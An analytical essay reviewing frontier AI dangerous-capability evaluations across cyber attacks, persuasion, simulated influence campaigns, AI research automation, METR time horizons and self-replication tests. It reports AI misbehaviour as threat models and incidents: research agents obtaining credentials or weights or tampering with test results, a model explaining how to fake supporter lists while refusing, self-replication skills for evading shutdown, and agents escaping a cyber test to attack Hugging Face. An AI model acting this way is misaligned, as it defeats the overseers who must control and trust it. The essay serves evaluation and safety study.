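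A bigger limitation is that OpenAI describes two successes but doesn't say how many targets it tried. It writes that the targets included a browser and a kernel, so there may have been others. Success on two of two targets would be much more alarming than success on two of twenty. The number of failures also matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems.

Irregular's FrontierCyber has a fixed set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, so it shows what share of them a model can solve. Each challenge has a goal that the evaluator can verify, but no planted flaw or set route. Some require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved using a known flaw in a realistic setup. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by how difficult the company expected each challenge to be.

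| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions of difficulty weren't very good. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Apparently, what humans expect to be difficult differs from what is difficult for models. The Elite challenges do seem to be harder, though. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time at its 39% success rate on Hard challenges.

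Solved challenges also differ in how serious the attack is. In one, Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that lets an attacker with network access run commands on the server. In another, it gained control of a browser's engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the layer that normally contains such an attack, so it wasn't a complete attack on a browser as people use it. In a third, an app on an up-to-date phone could change or delete text messages it only had permission to read. All three count as successes, but the database attack could do the most damage.

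Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's successes against the browser and the kernel. The difference may be due to test conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access and a team of subagents on a few chosen targets, whereas Irregular ran 226 challenges without public internet access. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently. I would give OpenAI's successes more weight when judging what Astra can do at its best, and Irregular's results more weight when judging how often it succeeds across many targets.

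Irregular's shorter tasks, the Atomic Challenges, cover part of what AISI's ranges leave out. Astra's average success rate was 100% both in simulated network attacks (94% for Sol) and in finding and exploiting flaws (85% for Sol). In evasion, presumably of security tools, it scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. Evasion is the skill that matters most against an alert defender, so these results, though limited to 22 challenges across the three areas, are a good reason not to assume that a model that beats an undefended network will also beat a defended one.

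### The November models

OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol its most capable released models for cyber security, and both are at the Critical level. Thezvi thinks the tests in the system card suggest a moderate improvement over GPT-6 Astra, though he finds them hard to interpret. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

These findings can all be true. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as its predecessor in about 36% of the time and for about 39% of the cost. A test with a generous budget that counts only successes wouldn't show that improvement. Nobody knows the highest possible score on FrontierCyber. Capture-the-flag authors always know that a solution exists, but Irregular plants no flaws, so some of the products may not have one that anyone could exploit within the rules, and a better model couldn't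 solve those.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell when a test on real products has saturated, but evaluators can track cost instead. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Lower costs also matter for risk, because they let an attacker try more targets on the same budget.

AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so there is no comparison yet with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on this range. AISI plans to test other companies' models, but the range may not separate the strongest ones, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeed every time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

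## Persuasion and manipulation tests

Persuasion tests try to measure a change in what somebody believes or does, which a program can't check the way it can check the flag that ends some cyber tests. Evaluators can ask people for their opinions, but people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or return to their old view within weeks. Paid participants also sit through conversations they might ignore at home.

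Evaluators have tried three designs. In the cheapest, the tested model tries to persuade another model, which plays the target. In another, evaluators measure real people's opinions or actions before and after a conversation with the model. In the newest, the model runs a whole influence campaign on simulated social media.

### Games between models

In its system cards from 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI reported results from two games in which one model tries to manipulate another. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another model to give it money. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to say a secret word without making it suspicious. A program can score both games, so a developer can easily repeat them for every new model.

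Neither game requires the persuader to change the target's beliefs. The target loses nothing by saying an ordinary word, and it couldn't have spent the money in MakeMePay anyway. The score also depends on which model plays the target. A more suspicious target would lower the same persuader's score, so scores from two system cards are comparable only if both used the same target.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) put most of the models it tested in a "yellow zone" for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. The yellow zone is an early-warning band below the level the laboratory considers intolerable. A 2026 update tested newly released models on how well they persuade other models.

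### Conversations with people

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute compared AI models with human persuaders, giving the humans every advantage they could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. Software then connected them at random to an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. They chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any drift in the ratings unrelated to persuasion.

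To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. Later, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that could show what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

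| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the other rows pool three experiments. Measured the same way as the last row, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points. Their own improvement of 1.0 point could easily be chance.

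The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so the average doesn't show what percentage of people it convinced. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some opponents near the middle of the scale would have switched sides after any conversation, so the difference between the AI and the humans is more informative than the 48%.

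The AI's lead seems to depend on how much it can write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does suggest that the AI's lead might not carry over to speech, since its average reply would take about two minutes to speak at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute.

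### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had already linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. In it, 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point.

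The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. So a new model may be more persuasive than the last even if it is only slightly more capable overall. Testing with a single plain prompt is also likely to understate what a model can do.

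The same changes often made models less accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the reason the model was persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

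In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up. A shift in opinion therefore doesn't show whether a model informed or misled someone, so evaluators measuring manipulation also have to check what the model said.

### From opinions to money

A change of opinion often doesn't lead to action. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work found that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations: participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

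Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If it was near the top of that range, the AI was less than twice as effective.

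The decision was also much easier than the one canvassers usually ask people to make. In its real campaigns for Save the Children, the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of £36.50 each. Giving away part of a £1 bonus received minutes earlier is a real action, but it is weak evidence of how many people would give £36.50 of their own money or change their vote.

### Fading and reach

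In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

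The remaining 1.9 points are more than a steady decline would leave. If about 40% of the effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained. The two studies used different models and participants, so their results can't be plotted as a single curve, but most of the fading seems to happen early. The small lasting effect is also evidence against the suspicion that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

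A persuasive model's effect on national opinion depends on how many people talk to it. If one voter in twenty talks to it and moves by 12.9 points, average opinion shifts by about 0.6 points at first, and by 0.1 points once the individual effect has faded to 1.9. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, though nobody has tested this properly. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that people would keep up long political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey.

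Like uplift trials, persuasion experiments with people are slow and imprecise. The slowed-down AI had about 1,400 conversations, and the estimate of how far it fell behind the ordinary AI still had a margin of error of about 1.4 points. An experiment of that size would often fail to detect the 1.6-point difference expected from ten times as much computing power. The four experiments took seven months, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks apart. A developer who wants a result before each release therefore has a strong reason to use simulated people.

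### Simulated influence campaigns

Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could run an influence operation by itself. Its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place, but without those safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a revised version of the test. The model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks, using tools to create and acquire accounts, post on several simulated platforms and track the results. The simulation bans some accounts and limits how often the model can post, as real platforms do. In one scenario, the campaign's goal is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it is to inflame divisions within a country. The model attempts each scenario eight times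 at each of three levels of difficulty. Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level for helpful-only versions of its models.

| Model (helpful-only) | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 clearly ranks first. The order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the scenario, and their half-point difference on voter suppression means little with eight attempts each.

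Anthropic has two thresholds for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and Claude simulates the people in it.

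The scale had little room left even before Mythos 5.1. In July, Anthropic judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be well below what an autonomous operation needs, although it scored 26 out of 32 in the polarisation scenario. Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points more in that scenario and 6 points more in the other. If a model well below the danger level already gets four-fifths of the marks, the test can't show much about models near that level.

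The fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario. This is reassuring about open requests for a voter-suppression campaign, but a more careful operator would ask for one innocent-looking piece at a time. Anthropic's multi-turn election tests are closer to that situation, and Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in them 90% of the time, give or take 5 points. In one conversation, it repeatedly refused to write a list of supporters with invented identities but described how to construct one as it refused.

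### Can a simulated target stand in for a person?

For Tier 1, a simulated target is a reasonable proxy. A program can check whether a model opens accounts, replaces banned ones and keeps to a schedule for weeks, whatever the audience thinks of the posts. Testing whether a model can discourage real voters would also be unethical.

Tier 2 is different because half of its definition concerns what happens in people's minds. Unlike real voters, who scroll past most campaign messages, a simulated voter reads every one. The simulation also leaves out the influence of friends who disagree with the campaign and the chance that voters will change their minds again before the next election. When Claude plays both persuader and target, the persuader may tend to produce the kinds of arguments that sway the target, which could inflate the score.

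The 2025 study provides some evidence that a model can learn what changes people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 real conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. Another model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the trained version chose among them. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive with real people, but it added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. The predictor was trained on measured changes in opinion, unlike a model that only plays the part of a voter.

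A developer could check its simulated people by having them talk to persuaders whose effect on real people is known. The simulated people should be persuaded most by the unrestricted AI, less by the coached debaters or the slowed-down AI, and least by random laypeople. If they aren't, their scores are weak evidence about persuasion. The UK institute withholds nearly all the transcripts because they often contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive models. Outsiders therefore can't easily run this check on the existing conversations, though the institute could. Even simulated people who passed might be persuaded far more or far less than real people are.

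### Whether persuasion belongs in a safety framework

Developers disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI made it one of four tracked categories in its first framework, alongside cyber security, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, promising "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked.

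OpenAI explained, as quoted by thezvi, that its rules for model behaviour already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds safeguards to enforce this. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or dealing with it under its existing rules.

The experiments give OpenAI's decision some support. An effect that mostly fades within months is hard to call irreversible, and it builds up over many conversations, unlike an attack that kills thousands of people at once. But a ban on political manipulation is a safeguard that doesn't measure capability or apply to models that other people run. In the 2025 study, choosing among 12 replies made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This also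 weakens the case for testing only the newest models, since a propagandist may not need one.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, citing concern about misuse in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that it had developed new tests for this, which involve human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the level exploratory and said that it also bases tests of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on those in its latest manipulation study. The company kept the category in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

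Anthropic's two tiers are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements in places such as California and the EU. Google's level covers direct conversations between a person and a model, while Anthropic's test is about running a campaign. One model could be very persuasive in conversation but lose all its accounts within a day, while another could write mediocre posts but get them in front of millions of people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so the second model might well be more dangerous for mass persuasion.

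## Autonomy tests: AI research and self-replication

In Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, testers chose the goal and the model ran the campaigns itself. Evaluators use autonomy tests to find out what else a model can do with little or no human help. The term covers tests for two separate concerns, AI research and self-replication.

One worry is that a model speeds up AI development. This can happen without anything going wrong, if researchers give the model work, it does the work well, and more capable models arrive before anybody has prepared for them. The other worry is that a model gets hold of money and computers, copies itself onto them and keeps running where nobody can easily switch it off. Self-replication takes skills closer to a system administrator's than a scientist's, so a model could be good at AI research and poor at self-replication, or the reverse. The UK AI Security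 Institute sorts its autonomy tasks into simplified AI research, simplified self-replication, and precursors, which are skills a model would need before it could do anything hazardous.

Of these two capabilities, OpenAI has set thresholds only for AI research. Its 2025 framework lists self-replication as a research category, meaning the company studies it but has not set a level that triggers safeguards. The two risks overlap when a model does research inside the company, because it needs access to code, computers and sometimes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes, includes research agents that obtain credentials or weights. It also includes agents that alter test results or training data, changes that could go unnoticed and make later models less safe.

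### OpenAI's five research tests

OpenAI introduced its current suite in July 2026. Among the older tests, Monorepo-Bench was close to saturation, and OPQA turned out to contain problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models released that month reached the High threshold for AI research.

| Test | Task | What the score measures |
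|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the cause of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a fast, correct program for OpenAI's own chip | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard more quickly | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model on one benchmark | Share of the gap to its developer's finished version closed |
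| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among reference solutions made with extra computing power |

In the debugging test, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold for High, and it expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills because finding a bug mostly means searching a lot of information and doesn't require building anything new. In the six tasks that concern alignment, the model isn't told what to look for and has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment that OpenAI's researchers once found.

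Each bug is worth 2.4 points, and the standard error of Astra's score is about 6.5 points, so a slightly better model could cross a nearby threshold by luck. The set contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. Bugs that researchers gave up on or never noticed might be harder, and a model that could find those would speed up research more than the score indicates.

KernelGen 1P tests how well a model writes fast kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a specialised chip. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, so this skill eases shortages of both computing power and engineers. The test uses OpenAI's own chip, and a model has probably seen much less public code for it than for common chips. The rules forbid cheating, such as doing the calculation on an ordinary processor or faking the timing. OpenAI says Astra performs strongly.

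For NanoGPT, the model gets one high-end processor and a working training program, and tries to reach the same quality in less time. With t for training time, the reward is

(t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline,

with anything below 0 counted as 0. If the baseline takes 60 minutes and the model's version takes 30, the reward is 0.5. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it needs 27.62% of the baseline time and is about 3.6 times as fast.

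Each doubling of speed adds less to the score than the one before. The first earns 50%, the second adds 25 points, and the third adds only 12.5. The speed-up can be recovered from the score as 1 / (1 − reward). Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the task doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the scale of a frontier model. In a similar public contest, people train a small language model as fast as they can and publish their code. If OpenAI's version resembles this contest, a model could score well by reproducing techniques from that code.

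PostTrainBench Lite starts from a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The agent has five hours to choose data, pick a training method and run it. OpenAI compares the result with the version that the small model's own developer finished and released. With S for the score on the target benchmark, the reward is

(S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base),

again limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the untrained version scores 20, the developer's version 70 and the agent's version 50, the reward is 0.6. A second model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and any run it catches gets zero.

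The agent has an easier job than the developer did, since it only has to raise one score, while the developer needed a model that was good at many things. But the reward is capped at 1, so the agent gets no extra credit for beating the developer's version, even by a wide margin. The reward can also be noisy when the gap between the two reference scores is small. For example, AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks, has 30 maths questions. If the base model got 10% right and the developer's version 30%, one more correct answer would raise the reward by 0.17.

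MLE-Bench Revised uses problems from websites such as Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate predictor from a set of data. OpenAI kept the most informative problems from its 2024 version and replaced the rest with ones from 2025 and 2026. The agent may submit up to three times, and can use its score on the test data to improve its solution between submissions. OpenAI ranks the result against solutions it generated beforehand with extra computing power, so a score in the 50th percentile doesn't mean the model is as good as a typical human competitor. If OpenAI made a new reference set with a stronger model, the same solution would rank lower.

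In all five tests, someone other than the model chose the goal, and a computer can check the result. None of them measures how well a model can decide which questions are worth an experiment, which is also part of a researcher's job.

### From below High to High

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and judged it below High for AI research. High means roughly that a model helps OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer would. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not.

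The suite had not changed, but OpenAI now labels debugging and KernelGen as "Initial Stage" tests and the other three as "Secondary Stage". Judging by the labels, good results on the easier tests lead OpenAI to look harder at the others. thezvi singles out the gain on NanoGPT as a huge jump, and takes it as a sign of how quickly a model can go from little help with a task to very useful. The reward formula is a reason to take a large gain seriously, because a model that went from 40% to 70%, for example, would have doubled its speed-up from 1.7 to 3.3 times the baseline.

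He doubts the five tests alone give a good picture, but thinks they are enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. Several tests show substantial differences between Astra and Sol, but the two models are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. An overall index could easily miss a difference in a few research skills. Both models may also be near the threshold but on different sides of it, in which case the labels make them look more different than they are.

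EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) presents the rating as separating the two models. However, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at High that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier. This matters more than usual for this risk because a model can speed up AI research inside the company without being released.

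The contents list of OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 lists tests for the next level up, Critical, in biology and cyber, but not in AI research. One way for a model to reach Critical in AI research is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can measure this, because OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of improvement or said how many months "several" means. This objection is strong, because developers decide which models count as a new generation and can bring a release forward or delay it for commercial reasons. By the time OpenAI had confirmed several months of fivefold progress, it would also have made as much progress as a year or more at the 2024 pace would produce. The post also objects that AI research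 was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 card without an outside evaluator. It proposes that OpenAI should halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of very different tasks by how long each takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR has skilled people do the tasks, which are mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no human attempts, it estimates the time. It then runs a model several times on each task and records whether each run succeeds.

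Models usually do worse on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the successes and failures. It uses the logarithm of task length, so that every doubling counts as one equal step. The difference between 15 and 30 minutes then counts as much as the difference between 8 and 16 hours. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

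The fit determines two numbers, β and h. The steepness β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% at task length h, where t/h is 1, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 30-minute tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 2 on the long ones. The odds fall eightfold as task length doubles three times, so they halve with each doubling (β is 1). Starting from 30 minutes, they become even after two doublings, so the model's time horizon is two hours, even though no task was exactly that long.

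| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's two-hour horizon means that it fails half of two-hour tasks, so no one could rely on it for them. Its horizon at 80% success is only 30 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be minutes or all night.

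The human times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues describe a comparison in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times may therefore save an experienced employee only a few minutes. For its charts of software and cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute asks experts to estimate how long each task would take instead of timing people. This is cheaper but adds another source of error.

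### Running out of long tasks

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later cut the values for recent models by up to 20% after correcting its curve fitting. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, but METR could not determine how much longer its horizon was.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, as in the example, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve half of all 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve two-thirds. On five such tasks, they would average 2.5 and 3.3 successes, so METR could not reliably tell the two models apart from those tasks alone. Shorter tasks help a little, but the better model's advantage on them is smaller, and using them requires assuming that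 the curve keeps its shape on longer tasks. A single faulty task that nobody can solve could also change the result a lot.

METR has said since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. Readers who see a horizon of several days for a newer model may therefore want to check whether METR has a new task suite or somebody has extrapolated from the old trend.

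Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. If METR wanted 20 two-month tasks, with three people attempting each, it would have to pay for ten years of skilled work. Good tasks of that length are also rare, because the goal of a two-month project usually shifts along the way and a program can't easily check the result.

The main difficulty with making a two-month horizon the trigger for a halt is that nobody can currently measure one. Two months of working time is about 330 hours, or 20 times what METR can measure reliably. The proposal is still better in one way than the threshold it would replace, which nobody has defined, because an outside body could work towards measuring a two-month horizon and everyone could see how far away it was. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would take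 about a year and a half to grow from 16 hours to two months.

### Measuring the work itself

Developers can also look at how much of their own research the models already do, as Anthropic does alongside its tests. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising the work.

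These measures have a big advantage over a test, because real work always provides more long tasks. They also cover the vague instructions, old code and changing goals that evaluators remove to make a task easy to score. If a model's test scores jumped but researchers at the company used it no more than before, that would be a good reason to doubt the scores.

But Claude can write most of the code without speeding up research by the same proportion. Anthropic's yardstick for its AI research threshold has been two years of progress in one. Suppose that writing code is 40% of the effort of research and that Claude does 80% of it without taking up anybody's time. People would still have 68% of the original work to do, so research would go about 1.5 times as fast. Even if Claude wrote all the code, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Claude also writes some code that nobody would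 have bothered to write by hand, so its share of the code overstates the time it saves.

The 26% figure is closer to what the threshold is about, because leading a project involves more than writing code. But the figure depends on who decides what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the projects. A model rating similar models' work may be too generous, or may credit the agent that wrote the final report rather than the person who had the idea. Anthropic could test for this by having researchers rate a random sample of the projects without seeing the model's ratings.

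OpenAI publishes similar figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents' effort was still below the humans'. By mid-August, the median researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were spending more than $7,000.

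Those numbers measure effort and cost, which both rise even if a researcher starts four agents and discards three of the results. The number of experiments per researcher is a better measure of output. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its researchers also had more computing power by then, so agents alone don't explain the record. Agents had also taken on more work at most stages of research since January, but they still did little high-level planning.

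The same report announced that OpenAI had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. That same week, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below High. The two statements are compatible, because an intern needs more supervision than a mid-career engineer, and people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. But the gap between the statements is small and depends on how OpenAI interprets its own definitions. Companies have reasons to tell customers that a system is impressive while describing it as unremarkable under a safety policy.

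Staff impressions are weaker evidence still. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time the tools save. Outside measurements, such as METR's estimate of the research speed-up inside Anthropic, are therefore useful.

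### Self-replication in parts

Evaluators can't responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it can keep itself running, so since the Alignment Research Center's work on GPT-4 in 2023 they have tested parts of the problem separately. The UK institute's RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example. It divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, test the skills these stages require.

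Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models Black and colleagues tested, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and obtain model weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run, and setting up copies that would keep working. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

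A pass@10 above 50% is a low bar, because a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The measure is useful if the model can retry without consequences, but a failed identity check might close an account, and a clumsy attempt to access model weights might alert a security team.

On the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, the success rate of the best model available rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute generally ran each task ten times. Models also improved at ordinary software tasks over the same period. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. This may explain much of the rise in self-replication scores, since programmers routinely rent servers and install software on them.

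An average score of 60% is weak evidence about whether a model could complete the whole process. If the model passed each of the four stages 60% of the time, independently, and couldn't retry, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it got the same average by always passing some tasks and always failing others, including an essential one, it would never complete all four, however often it tried. Readers therefore need the results for each stage, especially the weakest.

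Testing each step separately also misses how one step affects the next. An evaluator gives the model a fresh start on each task, with the earlier steps already done properly. In a real attempt, the model would have to deal with its own earlier mistakes, such as an account in a name it can't verify or a server too small for its weights. It would also have to earn or steal enough money to keep running, which would be about $14,600 a month if one copy needed a server that rents for $20 an hour. A test that lasts a few hours can't show whether it would. Meanwhile, cloud companies and the model's developer would be trying to shut it down.

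Component tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Failing the identity checks would matter little if a person helped with them, and Black and colleagues mention human help as one way to fill in missing skills. A model might also find a route that doesn't need one of the components, for example by using unsecured computers.

Evaluators could test the connections between stages by running them all in a closed network with imitation banks and cloud companies, much as cyber ranges combine separate hacking skills. The network would need very good isolation, because a model practising escape might actually get out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

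The institute's finding that no model had tried to copy itself spontaneously covers models released up to October 2025. It describes what those models tended to do, but they could already do many of the component tasks of self-replication when asked.

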